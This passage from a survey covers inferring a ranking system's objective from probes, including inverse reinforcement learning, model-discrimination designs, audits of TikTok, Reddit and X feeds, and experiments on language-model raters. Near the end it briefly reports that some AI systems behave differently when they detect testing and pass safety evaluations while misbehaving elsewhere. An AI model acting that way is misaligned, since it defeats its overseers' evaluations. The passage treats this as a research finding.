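Cao and colleagues needed only two environments because the frequencies of their agents' random choices show how much the options differ in value. Amin and Singh's agent never errs, so the experimenter has to search for the point at which its choice changes.

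Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic for an experimenter to have this much control. To apply the method to a feed, an outsider would have to choose how each list affects users.

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), each task adds a known reward to the agent's unknown one, and an investigator who can choose the tasks freely can identify the unknown reward. The equivalent for a ranker would be adding a known bonus to an article's score. If the article needs three extra points to overtake its rival, the rival was three points ahead. An operator could run this test on its own system, but an outsider usually couldn't.

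### Choosing from a limited set of environments

Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who must choose from a fixed set of environments. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. The only reward may be at x, or there may also be a smaller one at square y, which the agent collects whenever y lies on a shortest path to x. To test this, the experimenter can move the walls. One new layout shows that y is rewarding. In another, the agent goes to y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least 11, which limits how much larger the reward at x can be.

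Their greedy method chooses the environment that is sure to remove the most volume from the set of consistent rewards, whatever the agent does in it. An environment removes less volume if others have already removed some of the same rewards. Because of these diminishing returns, the greedy method is guaranteed to remove, with about 4.6n environments, at least 99 percent of the volume that the best possible strategy is sure to remove with n.

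Amin and Singh tested the method on a 10 × 10 grid whose walls the experimenter could rearrange. One random square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The experimenter saw which move the agent would make from every square. They measured error as the largest mistake in the estimated reward of any square.

| Choice of mazes | Number of mazes | Average error |
|---|---|---|
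| Best result from a single maze | 1 | Above 5 |
| Better of two random methods | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy | 25 | 0.27 |

An estimate that found the large reward but missed all five small ones would have an error of 1. The average error with random mazes was barely lower than that and seemed to have stopped falling. The greedy method had an average error small enough to distinguish a reward of 1 from none, even though it considered only ten candidate mazes per round and estimated volumes from 1,000 sampled rewards. These agents always made the best move, so the results don't show how well the method works when agents make mistakes.

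*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also chooses each environment based on earlier behaviour. It reports that this reduces the data needed, and that the learned rewards hold up better when the environment's dynamics change.

### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* gives a simple way to choose comparisons for a ranker that sorts by a weighted sum of known features. The algorithm takes the items in random order and compares each new item with the earlier ones, skipping any pair whose order is already certain. A pair's order is certain if every weight vector in the cone of consistent weights puts the same item first. For example, once comparing the (8, 3) and (5, 7) articles has shown that w is above 4/7, the algorithm can skip any two articles whose threshold is 1/2.

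With n items and d free weights, the algorithm needs on average at most a constant times d × log n comparisons. The proof assumes that the investigator knows every item's features, that the features have no special pattern, that the ranker's answers are always consistent, and that every order the rule can produce is equally likely. Despite this average, some arrangements of items can require n − 1 comparisons, even with only two free weights.

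Random comparisons are much less efficient. With 100 items and four features, an investigator would need to compare at least about 3,900 of the 4,950 possible pairs for an even chance of determining the whole order. The order carries at most 34 bits of information, so any method needs at least about 35 comparisons. In simulations with 100 items, the adaptive algorithm never needed more than twice that minimum.

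When answers can be wrong but the errors are independent, the investigator can repeat each comparison and take the majority answer. This doesn't work for a deterministic ranker, which would repeat the same wrong answer. In such cases, the algorithm checks the order of two items by comparing each with other items that may rank between them. The paper's test of this method used human judgements of how similar 100 sounds were, with each sound placed on a two-dimensional map. The algorithm used 14.5 percent of the comparisons, and its rankings contradicted 31 percent of the judgements. Rankings read directly from the map contradicted 23 percent, so most of the disagreement came from the map rather than the missing comparisons.

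Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, instead take noise into account when choosing each question. They measure a question's value by its information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the objective were known

The subtraction matters because an answer can be unpredictable without being informative. Two identical articles each come first half the time under any objective, so comparing them yields no information. Suppose the rater makes Bradley–Terry errors and is equally likely to reward only accuracy or only prominence. Comparing A with B then yields about 0.013 bits, because A usually comes first under either objective. Comparing an accurate article from an obscure outlet (9, 2) with a careless one from a famous outlet (3, 8) yields 0.975 bits.

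Canal and colleagues show that choosing questions this way also tends to shrink the volume of plausible objectives. But a small volume does not guarantee a small error. With two unknown weights, a region 1 wide and 0.001 high has the same area as a square with sides of about 0.03, yet one of the weights could be almost anything.

In simulations with a map of 10,000 foods, their methods estimated users' tastes more accurately than the *Active Ranking* algorithm did, even when they assumed the wrong noise distribution. Asking random questions and analysing the answers with a noise model also worked better than the older adaptive methods.

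### Separating named rivals

An investigator who wants to decide between particular objectives needs a probe that the rater would answer differently under each, even if another probe would shrink the consistent set more. Once the rater has put (8, 3) above (5, 7), w is between 0.57 and 1. A pair with a threshold of 7/9 would remove about half of this range whatever the answer. But if the operator claims that w is 0.6 and a critic says it is 0.75, the rater would give the same answer in either case. The pair (6, 8) and (9, 1) divides the range less evenly but settles the dispute, because (6, 8) leads by one point at w = 0.6 and trails by half a point at w = 0.75.

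*Robust Discrimination Designs* describes a 1965 method by Hunter and Reiner for choosing between two models. The experimenter fits both models to the data so far and takes the next observation where their predictions differ most. But a model with adjustable parameters may also be able to fit the new observation.

Atkinson and Fedorov's criterion of 1975 allows for this. As Harman and Müller (2017), in *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination*, present it, the experimenter chooses the inputs that maximize

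T(ξ) = minimum over θ of ∫ (η₀(x) − η₁(θ, x))² dξ(x)

Here η₀ is the prediction of the model the experimenter assumes is true, η₁ is the prediction of a rival with parameters θ, and ξ sets how often to use each input x. The minimum is at the rival's best fit, so a large T means that no choice of θ makes the rival's predictions agree with those of the assumed true model.

Suppose a rater scores items by multiplying accuracy by prominence, and the rival theory is that it uses a weighted average, with an unknown weight w on accuracy. Writing each item as (accuracy, prominence), the rater ranks (4, 4), with a product of 16, above both (9, 1) and (1, 9), which have products of 9. A weighted average ranks (4, 4) above (9, 1) only if w is below 3/8, and above (1, 9) only if w is above 5/8. No w meets both conditions, so the two comparisons together rule out every weighted average, although either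 one alone would fit some.

The criterion treats the models unequally because it fixes one model's parameters before the experiment. *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* (2014) warns that the resulting design may be very sensitive to a wrong guess of those parameters. *Optimal discrimination designs* (2009) finds that when one linear model extends the other, the best designs usually contain too few distinct inputs to estimate all the parameters of the larger model. An investigator may therefore need one set of inputs to choose the form of the scoring function and another to estimate its weights.

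Maximum differentiation, which Wang and Simoncelli published in 2008, constructs a separate test for each model. According to *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, it creates a pair of inputs, one that makes one model's response as high as possible and one that makes it as low as possible, while keeping the other model's response the same. For the accuracy and prominence raters, one such pair is (6, 10) and (6, 0), which have equal accuracy. If the rater puts (6, 10) first whichever article the outsider submits first, it can't be scoring accuracy alone. The pair (10, 6) and (0, 6) tests the prominence rater in the same way. A rater with w = 0.6 would fail both tests, so the method can show that both theories are wrong.

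Finding inputs that separate complex models, such as neural networks, requires a computer search. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposes searching a large collection for inputs on which two models disagree, or generating new ones. At least one model must be wrong about each such input, and the investigator doesn't need to know the right answer in advance. The inputs can look ordinary or very unusual, depending on where the models differ most. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) extends the approach to several models at once, looking for sets of inputs that clearly distinguish each model from all the others.

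*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) used such inputs to study rankings made by people. In the study, 864 participants sorted pairs of faces by how different the two looked, six pairs at a time. The researchers compared these rankings with the predictions of six neural networks that had the same architecture but different training tasks or images. On random front-facing computer-generated faces, no network predicted the rankings significantly better than any other. But on pairs designed to make the networks disagree, two did significantly worse than the other four.

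The best network depended on the type of face. When the heads of the computer-generated faces turned, the best predictors were a network trained to infer a face's shape, texture, pose and lighting, and one trained to reconstruct photographs. On photorealistic faces, the best overall was a network trained to identify people in photographs. All six networks fell short of the accuracy that the agreement between participants would have allowed. A probe that separates two candidates therefore doesn't show that the better one is correct, or that it would also do better on another kind of input.

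### What a finite set of probes leaves open

However many probes an investigator uses, some other scoring function gives the same answers and differs elsewhere. Let s be the rater's scoring function and x₁ to x_k the features of all the articles in the probes. Then define

s′(x) = s(x) + c × |x − x₁|² × |x − x₂|² × … × |x − x_k|²

where |x − x₁| is the distance between article x and article x₁. The added term is zero for every article in the probes, so s and s′ rank them identically. For two articles outside the probes, a suitable value of c reverses the order unless their added terms happen to be equal. The new function is also smooth, so assuming smoothness would not exclude it. An investigator would have to limit how quickly the score can change between neighbouring articles.

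Probes can identify an objective only within an assumed class, so a conclusion such as "w is between 0.57 and 0.70" depends on that class. A rater with no weight w, which scores only accuracy but puts every outlet with a prominence below 2 at the bottom, would also place (8, 3) above (5, 7) and (6, 8) above (9, 1).

If the investigator assumes only that more accuracy or prominence never lowers an article's rank, fewer conclusions follow. If (8, 3) ranks above (5, 7), then (9, 4) must rank above (4, 6), because (9, 4) is higher than (8, 3) on both features and (4, 6) is lower than (5, 7) on both. But the two probe answers don't determine the order of (8, 2) and (6, 9).

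That pair is a good test of the weighted average because every w between 0.57 and 0.70 puts (6, 9) first, while the rater with the minimum prominence puts (8, 2) first. If the fitted class already predicts the answer to a comparison, making that comparison adds nothing when the class is right, but it can show that the class is wrong. The investigator therefore needs some comparisons that the *Active Ranking* algorithm would skip.

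Such checks work only if the class of candidate objectives is small compared with the number of probes. A weighted sum of features can fit almost any list that has no more articles than features. Text has hundreds of measurable features, so a perfect fit to a few hundred articles could be very weak evidence that the sum is the system's objective.

### Changing one feature of a real text

The ranker receives articles rather than scores such as (8, 3) and (5, 7), so an investigator has to change an article's claims to reduce its accuracy. This may also make the article shorter, vaguer or less consistent. If it then drops in the ranking, any of these changes could be responsible. Changing the outlet's name has similar side effects, because a name can imply a country, a political leaning and a house style as well as a degree of prominence.

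In their face experiments, Guo and colleagues could change the pose of computer-generated faces while keeping the identity the same. Their photorealistic faces looked more natural, but the program that produced them gave no explicit control over pose or lighting. An investigator of article rankings has a similar choice between artificial texts that differ in one known way and realistic texts that differ in several.

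A control edit can help isolate one feature. Suppose correcting an article's errors would also make it longer. The investigator could make a second version that keeps the errors but is as long as the corrected one, and submit both alongside the original. If the corrected version rises and the longer uncorrected one doesn't, length alone cannot explain the rise. Other side effects of the correction might explain it, so each needs its own control. The investigator can only control for those that somebody has thought of.

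To test the effect of an outlet's name, the investigator can put every name on every text. Comparing the same text under two names removes all differences in the writing, and using many names at each level of prominence helps average out the peculiarities of each. Neither step removes a trait that prominent outlets generally share. If the best-known outlets in the test are also the oldest, the ranker could be favoring age, and the investigator would have to find some old, little-known outlets to separate age from prominence.

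## Evidence from social media feeds and language-model raters

An investigator who can't edit a feed's posts can vary the user instead and see how the feed responds. These audits usually find a sensitivity, meaning that changing one input changes what the feed shows. A sensitivity is consistent with many objectives and reveals much less than the full scoring function, which specifies how much every feature counts. Language models that judge text allow more direct experiments, because anyone can edit the text. Researchers can also train a model on a known reward and check whether they can recover that reward.

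### Test accounts and donated data

A test account, or sock puppet, is an account controlled by a script. Investigators usually run two new accounts side by side, make one behave differently in one way, such as liking cooking videos, and compare their feeds. The alternative is data donation, in which real users request their own records from the platform, often under European data protection law (the GDPR), and give them to researchers.

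Donated records show how people behave, but the researcher has no control over that behavior. Someone who likes cooking videos probably also watches them to the end and follows cooks, so the effects of these actions are as hard to separate as those of collinear features. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026) cites a study of 347 TikTok users' donated data in which following and liking led to more uniform feeds. Other things these users did may account for part of that effect.

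Neither method usually reveals which candidate posts the feed didn't show. Without knowing those posts, an investigator can't write down the inequalities that a published list provides.

Comment sections are more like published lists, because different accounts see nearly the same comments in different orders. Yan and Wu trained ten TikTok accounts to look left-leaning and ten to look right-leaning. In a pilot, watching partisan videos alone produced no meaningful political personalization, so the accounts also searched for partisan channels and watched 50 of their videos a day for three days. Yan and Wu kept the 17 accounts whose TikTok recommendations matched the intended leaning. On 65 politically neutral videos about the 2024 US election, the two groups saw almost the same comments, but the order differed strongly on a quarter of the videos. This suggests that the order depends on an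 account's history. It is less clear whether the order favours comments that the user would agree with. Yan and Wu found preliminary signs of this on some of the five videos in a case study.

### Repeating an audit of TikTok

In 2022, Boeker and Urman reported that following a creator changed a TikTok feed more than anything else they tested, and that watching a video had about as much influence as liking it. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues tried to reproduce this audit and a similar one from 2024. The work took about nine person-months. The code for the first audit was incomplete, and the link to the code for the second no longer worked.

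In each test, two new accounts scrolled through 250 videos per session for four sessions, about a day apart. One account was a control, and the other liked some videos, followed some creators, watched some videos for longer or connected from another country. The researchers compared the videos' hashtags and play counts, expecting a personalized feed to move from popular videos to niche ones.

The videos shown to two accounts that behaved identically had an average hashtag similarity of only 10 percent, compared with 35 percent in the 2022 audit, although Mosnar and colleagues also report 25 to 38 percent for the control accounts in their location tests. To compare the effects of user actions, they used a looser measure that counts two videos as similar if any hashtag matches. Between the first and last 125 videos, similarity to the control fell by 2.06 percent for accounts that watched randomly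 chosen videos for longer and by 1.35 percent for accounts that chose them by topic. It did not fall for the accounts that liked or followed. Mosnar and colleagues concluded that watching is now the strongest signal, but the changes are small for such a noisy feed.

Play counts point to a different conclusion.

| What the test account did | Change in average play count, control | Change in average play count, test account |
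|---|---|---|
| Liked or followed at random | −18% | −67% |
| Liked according to set interests | −66% | −64% |
| Watched random videos for longer | −38% | −2% |
| Watched videos on set topics for longer | −64% | −70% |

On this measure, random liking and following had the largest effect, and watching random videos for longer seemed to make a feed less personalized than the control's. Mosnar and colleagues warn that the choice of metric alone can produce completely different findings.

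Some of the test actions may never have reached the recommender. After the audit, the researchers requested the accounts' data from TikTok. The watch histories were almost complete, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. Ordinary accounts that used only the website had the same gap. If TikTok disregards these actions on its website, the audit was comparing watching with doing nothing. Accounts that liked videos on set topics at first received fewer such videos than accounts that watched them for longer, but later received more. Mosnar and colleagues attribute this to a recommender that explores before it settles on the user's interests, but the likes couldn't have caused the difference if TikTok never registered them.

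The findings from 2022 and 2025 may differ because TikTok changed its algorithm, but the videos and the methods changed too. The 2022 accounts had looked for videos about a sports event held that year, so the new audit needed other topics. About a quarter of the items were now advertisements. In the earlier studies, accounts sometimes watched the videos of interest for less time than other videos, which could have hidden the effect of watching. Without the videos that the earlier accounts saw, nobody can work out how much each change contributed. Mosnar and colleagues repeated some of their tests soon afterwards with new accounts and found no significant differences, so the results were at least stable over a short period.

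TikTok also banned five of the accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards, and it may not show an ordinary feed to an account it already suspects. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, lists low reproducibility and short-lived results as weaknesses of current audits.

### Steering a feed by topic and mood

*AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that uses reinforcement learning to steer a feed towards a chosen topic and mood. The program receives a higher reward the closer the next video is to the target, and learns which actions bring the feed closer. The auditor defines this reward independently of TikTok's objective.

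The eight experiments on TikTok didn't use the learning part, because processing 1,000 videos would have taken at least eight hours and TikTok's bot detection interfered. Instead, the program liked a video if a language model was confident enough that it matched the target, and skipped it if not. The program did this for at least 100 videos, until it had liked four of the last ten. It then skipped another 50 to see whether the feed would go back to normal.

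After about 100 videos, the account that liked pet videos had received three times as many of them as a control account that only scrolled. The account that liked sports videos had received twice as many of those as the control. Liking sad videos regardless of topic made no visible difference, but an account that liked sad videos about mental health had received twice as many of them as the control by the 125th video and three times as many by the end.

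Le and colleagues suggest that TikTok personalizes by topic more than by mood, but sad videos on unrelated subjects may have had too little in common for the feed to detect a pattern so quickly. Each experiment also used only one account, so the study doesn't show how much two identical runs would differ. Mosnar and colleagues found large differences between identical accounts. The experiments are reasonable evidence that the feed responds to topic, but its lack of response to sadness is hard to interpret.

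### Accounts with the same history

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, reduced one source of variation by cloning accounts. They recorded the reports TikTok's mobile app sent about the videos an account had watched, then sent the same reports from new accounts. As a check, they cloned an account that had watched cooking videos. The four clones received about as many cooking videos as the original, and considerably more than three accounts with no history.

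The main study had 15 runs, five each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. An account first searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through 200 videos, watching only those on the topic, which made up 38 to 45 percent of its feed. The share was 1.5 to 8.5 percent for an account that skipped everything. Clones of the first account then expressed disinterest for 200 videos, either by skipping those on the topic or pressing "Not Interested". In the last phase, some of the clones went back to watching.

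A preliminary test with cooking videos measured the effect of each signal. Cooking made up 30.5 percent of the feed for accounts that kept watching such videos, 16 percent for those that skipped them and 4.75 percent for those that pressed the button. In the main study, accounts were scripted to watch each video before pressing the button. If the preliminary test did the same, the button alone caused the fall from 30.5 to 4.75 percent, and the comparison is as close to a controlled edit as a feed audit is likely to get.

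| Topic | Button reduced the topic more than skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after pressing the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A relapse means that an account that resumed watching videos on a topic received significantly more of them than a clone that kept expressing disinterest. Relapses were rarer after accounts used the button, but this doesn't necessarily mean that TikTok stores that signal for longer, because an account that sees few videos on a topic has few chances to start watching them again.

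These are also sensitivities, and they fit more than one objective. A feed that maximizes viewing might treat the button as evidence that the user will stop watching, and lower a video's predicted viewing from 0.6 to 0.2. A feed that also gives weight to users' wishes might leave the prediction at 0.6 and subtract a penalty of 0.4. Both feeds would give the video a score of 0.2. Relapses don't show which objective a feed has, because renewed watching could raise the first feed's prediction and count in the second as evidence that the user's wishes have changed.

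Kaplan and colleagues do not claim that real users would see effects of the same size. Their accounts had a single interest, expressed disinterest with unusual persistence and never took up a new topic. Real users might find other videos they like, which would push out the unwanted ones sooner.

### Eleven months of Reddit's popular posts

Reddit's r/popular feed shows all users the same posts in the same order, so researchers don't need test accounts. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, recorded the feed's top 100 posts every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023. They analysed a random 10,000 of the 134,661 posts they saw, which gave them about 1.5 million snapshots of individual posts.

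One model estimates the odds that a post in Reddit's top 50 will still be there two minutes later. Doubling the number of votes in the last ten minutes raised these odds by 161 percent, and doubling the total number of comments raised them by 92 percent. Doubling a post's age lowered them by 39 percent. Surprisingly, doubling its score (upvotes minus downvotes) lowered them by 48 percent.

Chan, Choi and colleagues take the negative coefficient on score as a hint that their model is incomplete, but the other features in the model may also explain it. The coefficient compares posts with the same number of recent votes, so a post with twice the score received a smaller share of its votes recently and may be past its peak. Doubling both score and recent votes raises the odds by 36 percent (2.61 × 0.52 = 1.36). The negative coefficient could therefore be part of a reward for growth rather than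 a penalty for upvotes.

Another of their models comes closer to a scoring function. It computes a hidden value for each post from a weighted sum of features, most of them on a logarithmic scale, and converts the value into a rank using fixed cut-off points. But a post's rank also depends on the other posts in its list, which fixed cut-offs don't account for. A Plackett–Luce model would have compared posts within the same list, though the sample contains only about seven of the 100 posts in an average list.

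Rank also affects the features that predict it. Posts higher in the feed attracted comments faster, so part of the link between comments and rank comes from rank's effect on comments. The same problem affects the finding on toxic comments and comments that moderators removed. Doubling their share was associated with 17 percent higher odds of staying in the top ten. Chan, Choi and colleagues say this neither shows nor rules out that Reddit designed the feed to promote such content. Nobody experimentally changed a post, so these associations are weaker evidence than the sensitivities from test accounts.

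### Checking an inferred rule against X's code

Researchers could in principle check an inferred scoring function against published code. No such code was available for the audits of TikTok and Reddit. X has released code, but the audit by Bekavac and Mayer shows why it allows only an incomplete check.

The 2025 release fully specifies some rules, such as removing posts more than 48 hours old before scoring. Other rules have default values that X can override. By default, the code multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow its author and by another 0.75 if it is a reply, so a reply from an author the user doesn't follow has its score multiplied by 0.5625. If an outsider estimated this combined factor at 0.4, the estimate could be wrong or X could be using other values. The release also contains code that no longer runs, including references to the 17 engagement weights of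 the 2023 ranker. An inferred rule that matched this code would match a ranker that X has replaced.

An audit also has to be compared with the right version of the code. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by fixed factors. In the 2025 release, an author's subscription is an input to a prediction model that X has not published, so the code doesn't show whether subscribing raises or lowers a post's score. Bekavac and Mayer note that outsiders can't confirm that the code a company discloses is the code it runs.

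Even the right version of the weights would be hard to compare with an estimate based on different features. In the 2023 weights that Bekavac and Mayer cite, a reply was worth 27 likes, and one that the post's author engaged with was worth 150. Suppose the formula adds the two terms, authors engage with one reply in ten, and an outsider can count replies but can't see which ones authors engaged with. The apparent weight of a reply is then 27 + 0.1 × 150 = 42 likes, a value that isn't in the code.

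Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranker and compared the effects of different scoring rules in a simulation calibrated to posts about the 2024 US election. An investigator could use such a simulation to produce rankings from known weights, then test whether a method recovers the weights from those rankings. Success would validate the method but wouldn't show that X uses those weights.

### Language models that judge information

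X's 2025 code can also use a language model as a rater. When this option is on, X's model Grok attaches 13 annotations to each post, and filters can remove posts it labels as spam, violent, adult or gory. Bekavac and Mayer found no definition of "spam" or "low quality" in the release. They warn that a label's name is weak evidence of its criteria, citing a "safety blocklist" in Meta's assistant Muse that included the websites of the BBC and the New York Times. Finding out a label's criteria would require submitting posts that differ in only one property.

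Researchers have run such experiments on models they can query directly. In *Source Framing Triggers Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Germani and Spitale had four models judge 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics, and varied the stated author. The models largely agreed with one another when they saw no author. When the researchers attributed the statements to a Chinese person, all four models agreed with the statements less, and DeepSeek's model showed the largest drop. Only the attribution had changed, so it must have caused the difference.

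In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein gave models web texts that supported opposite answers to a contentious question and recorded which answer the models chose. They also edited the texts to test individual features. A text's relevance to the question strongly influenced the models' choices, while scientific references and a neutral tone, which people consider important, had little effect.

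These experiments also found that a model's rating can depend on who the author is. A model that lowers its rating because of the author might be biased against that author, or it might be using the author's identity as evidence of accuracy, rightly or wrongly. The article rater is ambiguous in the same way, since it might reward prominence or use it to estimate accuracy. To investigate, one could tell the model that a trusted checker has confirmed the statement. If the author's name then stopped affecting the rating, the model had probably been using it as evidence.

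Agreement with experts doesn't resolve the ambiguity either. In *The Simulation of Judgment in Large Language Models* (2025), Loru and colleagues compared six models' ratings of news outlets with ratings from two expert organizations. They also compared how the models and human participants evaluated outlets. The models' ratings were similar to the experts', but the models used different criteria from the participants. Loru and colleagues suggest that associations between words may have influenced the models' ratings. A model that had learned which outlets people call unreliable could match the experts without assessing any articles.

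### Recovering a language model's training reward

When a language model's training reward is known exactly, researchers can test inverse reinforcement learning directly by comparing the reward it recovers with the true one. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) describes such a test on models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, trained to avoid toxic text. For both sizes, the recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic text much as the true reward did.

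The method did not recover a unique reward. In one set of results, seven reward models performed about equally well but differed in their weights and in the average rewards they gave to toxic and non-toxic texts. *Insights from the Inverse* treats this as a strength because the alternatives offer several plausible interpretations, and a developer can choose one or combine them. That may help someone who wants a reward for training another model, but an investigator still can't tell which reward the original model had.

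Separating toxic from non-toxic text is also a weak test of a recovered reward. A reward that only penalized swear words might do well on typical examples but would fail to penalize a politely worded threat.

*IR³* (2026) compares a model before and after training. It assumes that training multiplied the probability of each response y to a prompt x by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. With the noise scale set to 1, the reward is then

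R(x, y) = log(π₁(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + log Z(x)

where π₀ and π₁ are the probabilities before and after training, and Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. In practice, the method mixes one response from the trained model with several from the original, and trains a reward model to pick out the first. Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels, just as a constant added to every score cancels in the Plackett–Luce model.

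Suppose training raised the probability of an answer that cites a source from 10 to 20 percent and lowered the probability of an answer without a source from 10 to 5 percent. The first answer's reward must then be higher than the second's by log 2 − log 0.5, or 1.39. This figure measures how much training changed the probabilities, so it would be smaller if the developers had stopped early. It also doesn't show whether the reward was for the citation itself or for accuracy, length or some other property of the first answer. *IR³* acknowledges that several rewards can produce the same behaviour.

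*Learning from Failures* (2025) argues that earlier attempts on language models had this problem because they treated all pairs of examples alike. Its method explicitly uses failures, and it reports sharper and more stable reconstructions. The added stability is useful but doesn't show that the reconstructed reward is correct, since a method can return the same wrong reward every time.

### Accuracy and its correlates

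The audits of TikTok and Reddit measured topics, hashtags, moods and engagement, so they provide no evidence about whether those feeds reward accuracy. Li and Gao come closer to measuring accuracy, but they classify posts by the credibility of the linked websites, not by whether the posts' claims are true.

Their data show how a feed can seem to reward credibility without measuring it. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up an average of 46.4 percent of reactions to high-credibility posts and 33.0 percent of reactions to low-credibility ones. If one post of each kind had 100 reactions in these proportions, and all the reactions other than replies were likes, the 2023 weights of 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like would make the high-credibility post's reactions worth 653 and the low-credibility post's worth 479. X's formula uses predicted reactions instead of counts,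 but if the predictions followed this pattern, an outsider comparing posts with equal engagement would find that credible ones scored 36 percent higher, even though the formula has no term for credibility.

This advantage would disappear if low-credibility posts began to attract as many replies as high-credibility ones. Low-credibility posts can also make up for having fewer replies with likes and reposts, so in Li and Gao's simulations, changing the weights did little to reduce their exposure and sometimes increased it. A rule that held back posts until they were likely to attract enough replies and quotes worked better, though it also relies on a correlate of credibility.

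The experiments on language models show that the stated author and a text's relevance can change a model's judgement. They don't show how much weight the models give to accuracy, because changing the author or making a text more relevant doesn't make it more accurate. Measuring that weight would require pairs of texts with the same source, tone and relevance, in which a claim is true in one text and false in the other. Even then, a model that judged both texts the same might give weight to accuracy but fail to identify the true version.

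## Whether answers to unusual inputs reveal the ordinary objective

Two texts that differ only in whether one claim is true seldom compete in the same list. If a ranker puts the true version first, an investigator still has to show that accuracy also counts in its ordinary rankings. That step relies on three premises:

1. The rival objectives predict different answers to the probe.
2. The same process produces the answers to probes and the ordinary rankings.
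3. That process pursues an objective that extends to the probe.

If all three premises are true, the answer to an unusual input shows which of the rival objectives governs the ordinary rankings. Suppose the article rater ranks an accurate article from an obscure outlet (accuracy 9, prominence 2) above a careless one from a famous outlet (accuracy 3, prominence 8). By this argument, the rater rewards accuracy, even though its ordinary rankings fit prominence equally well. Any one of the premises can be false while the other two are true.

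### Rivals that adapt to the answer

A rater that scores only accuracy will rank an article with accuracy 9 and outlet prominence 2 above one with accuracy 3 and outlet prominence 8, and a rater that scores only prominence will do the reverse. But after seeing the more accurate article come first, a defender of the prominence theory could say that the rater scores articles by prominence unless the outlet's prominence is below 3, in which case it scores them by accuracy. Under this amended theory the articles score 9 and 8, so the more accurate one still comes first.

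The amended theory may be true, but the first probe can no longer test it. The pair (9, 4) and (3, 8) can test it, because the amended theory predicts that (9, 4) will rank lower, while the accuracy theory predicts the opposite. If investigators write down each rival theory's prediction before submitting the probe, including how each feature is measured under that theory, they can at least tell an original theory from an amended one.

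A well-known experiment needed a second probe for a similar reason. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that rewards only reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end. This was evidence against the theory that the agent pursued the coin, but its objective could still have been to move right or to move to the wall, because every level ended in a wall. The researchers then made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, as expected if its objective was to move right.

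Predictions also need a baseline, because an agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The standard agent may have got it more often only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not because it was attracted to coins.

### Rules that apply only to unusual inputs

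An article rater might score an article by prominence when its accuracy and prominence are within three points of each other, and by accuracy otherwise. It would rank ordinary articles A (accuracy 9, prominence 8), B (6, 6) and C (3, 2) by prominence, but it would put an unusual article with scores of (9, 2) above one with (3, 8) because the first is more accurate. An outsider who relied on the unusual pair would wrongly conclude that the rater ordinarily ranks articles by accuracy.

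An operator could reasonably adopt such a rule, for example because it believes fame is a poor guide when it doesn't match the quality of the work. Platforms also have filters for spam and suspicious accounts, which an investigator's submissions may trigger even if ordinary ones don't. Some AI systems behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that language models can pass a standard safety evaluation and still misbehave in other contexts.

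A rater's responses to conflicts between features can misrepresent its ordinary rankings, even if it always applies the same rule. Suppose it gives accuracy a weight of 0.4 and prominence a weight of 0.6. It then ranks an article with accuracy 2 and prominence 9 above one with accuracy 9 and prominence 2, by 6.2 points to 4.8. But if the outlets of ordinary articles all have a prominence between 6 and 7, while accuracy ranges from 0 to 10, prominence changes ordinary scores by at most 0.6 points and accuracy by up to 4. Accuracy therefore determines most of the ordinary order. The response to the conflict correctly shows which weight is larger, but the order of ordinary articles also depends on how much each feature varies.

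Researchers disagree about image classifiers for much the same reason. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, more often named the object that matched the texture, while people more often named the one that matched the shape. Many researchers concluded that these networks are biased towards texture.

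Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that these images show which cue a network follows when the two conflict, not how much it relies on each in ordinary photographs. They also object that the texture filled the background as well as the object, which strengthened its signal, and that it often included contours that belong to shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows further examples of shape information in the supposed texture cue. If the texture cue contains shape, a network that relies on shape might also choose the texture's category, so the rival hypotheses no longer predict different answers.

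Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs. A standard network kept 80 percent of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but 28 percent when they shuffled small patches to destroy local shape. People kept 76 percent of their accuracy after the same shuffling.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, reply that the shuffling may simply have destroyed more information. They measure the damage done by each alteration as

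damage = 1 − J_altered / J_original

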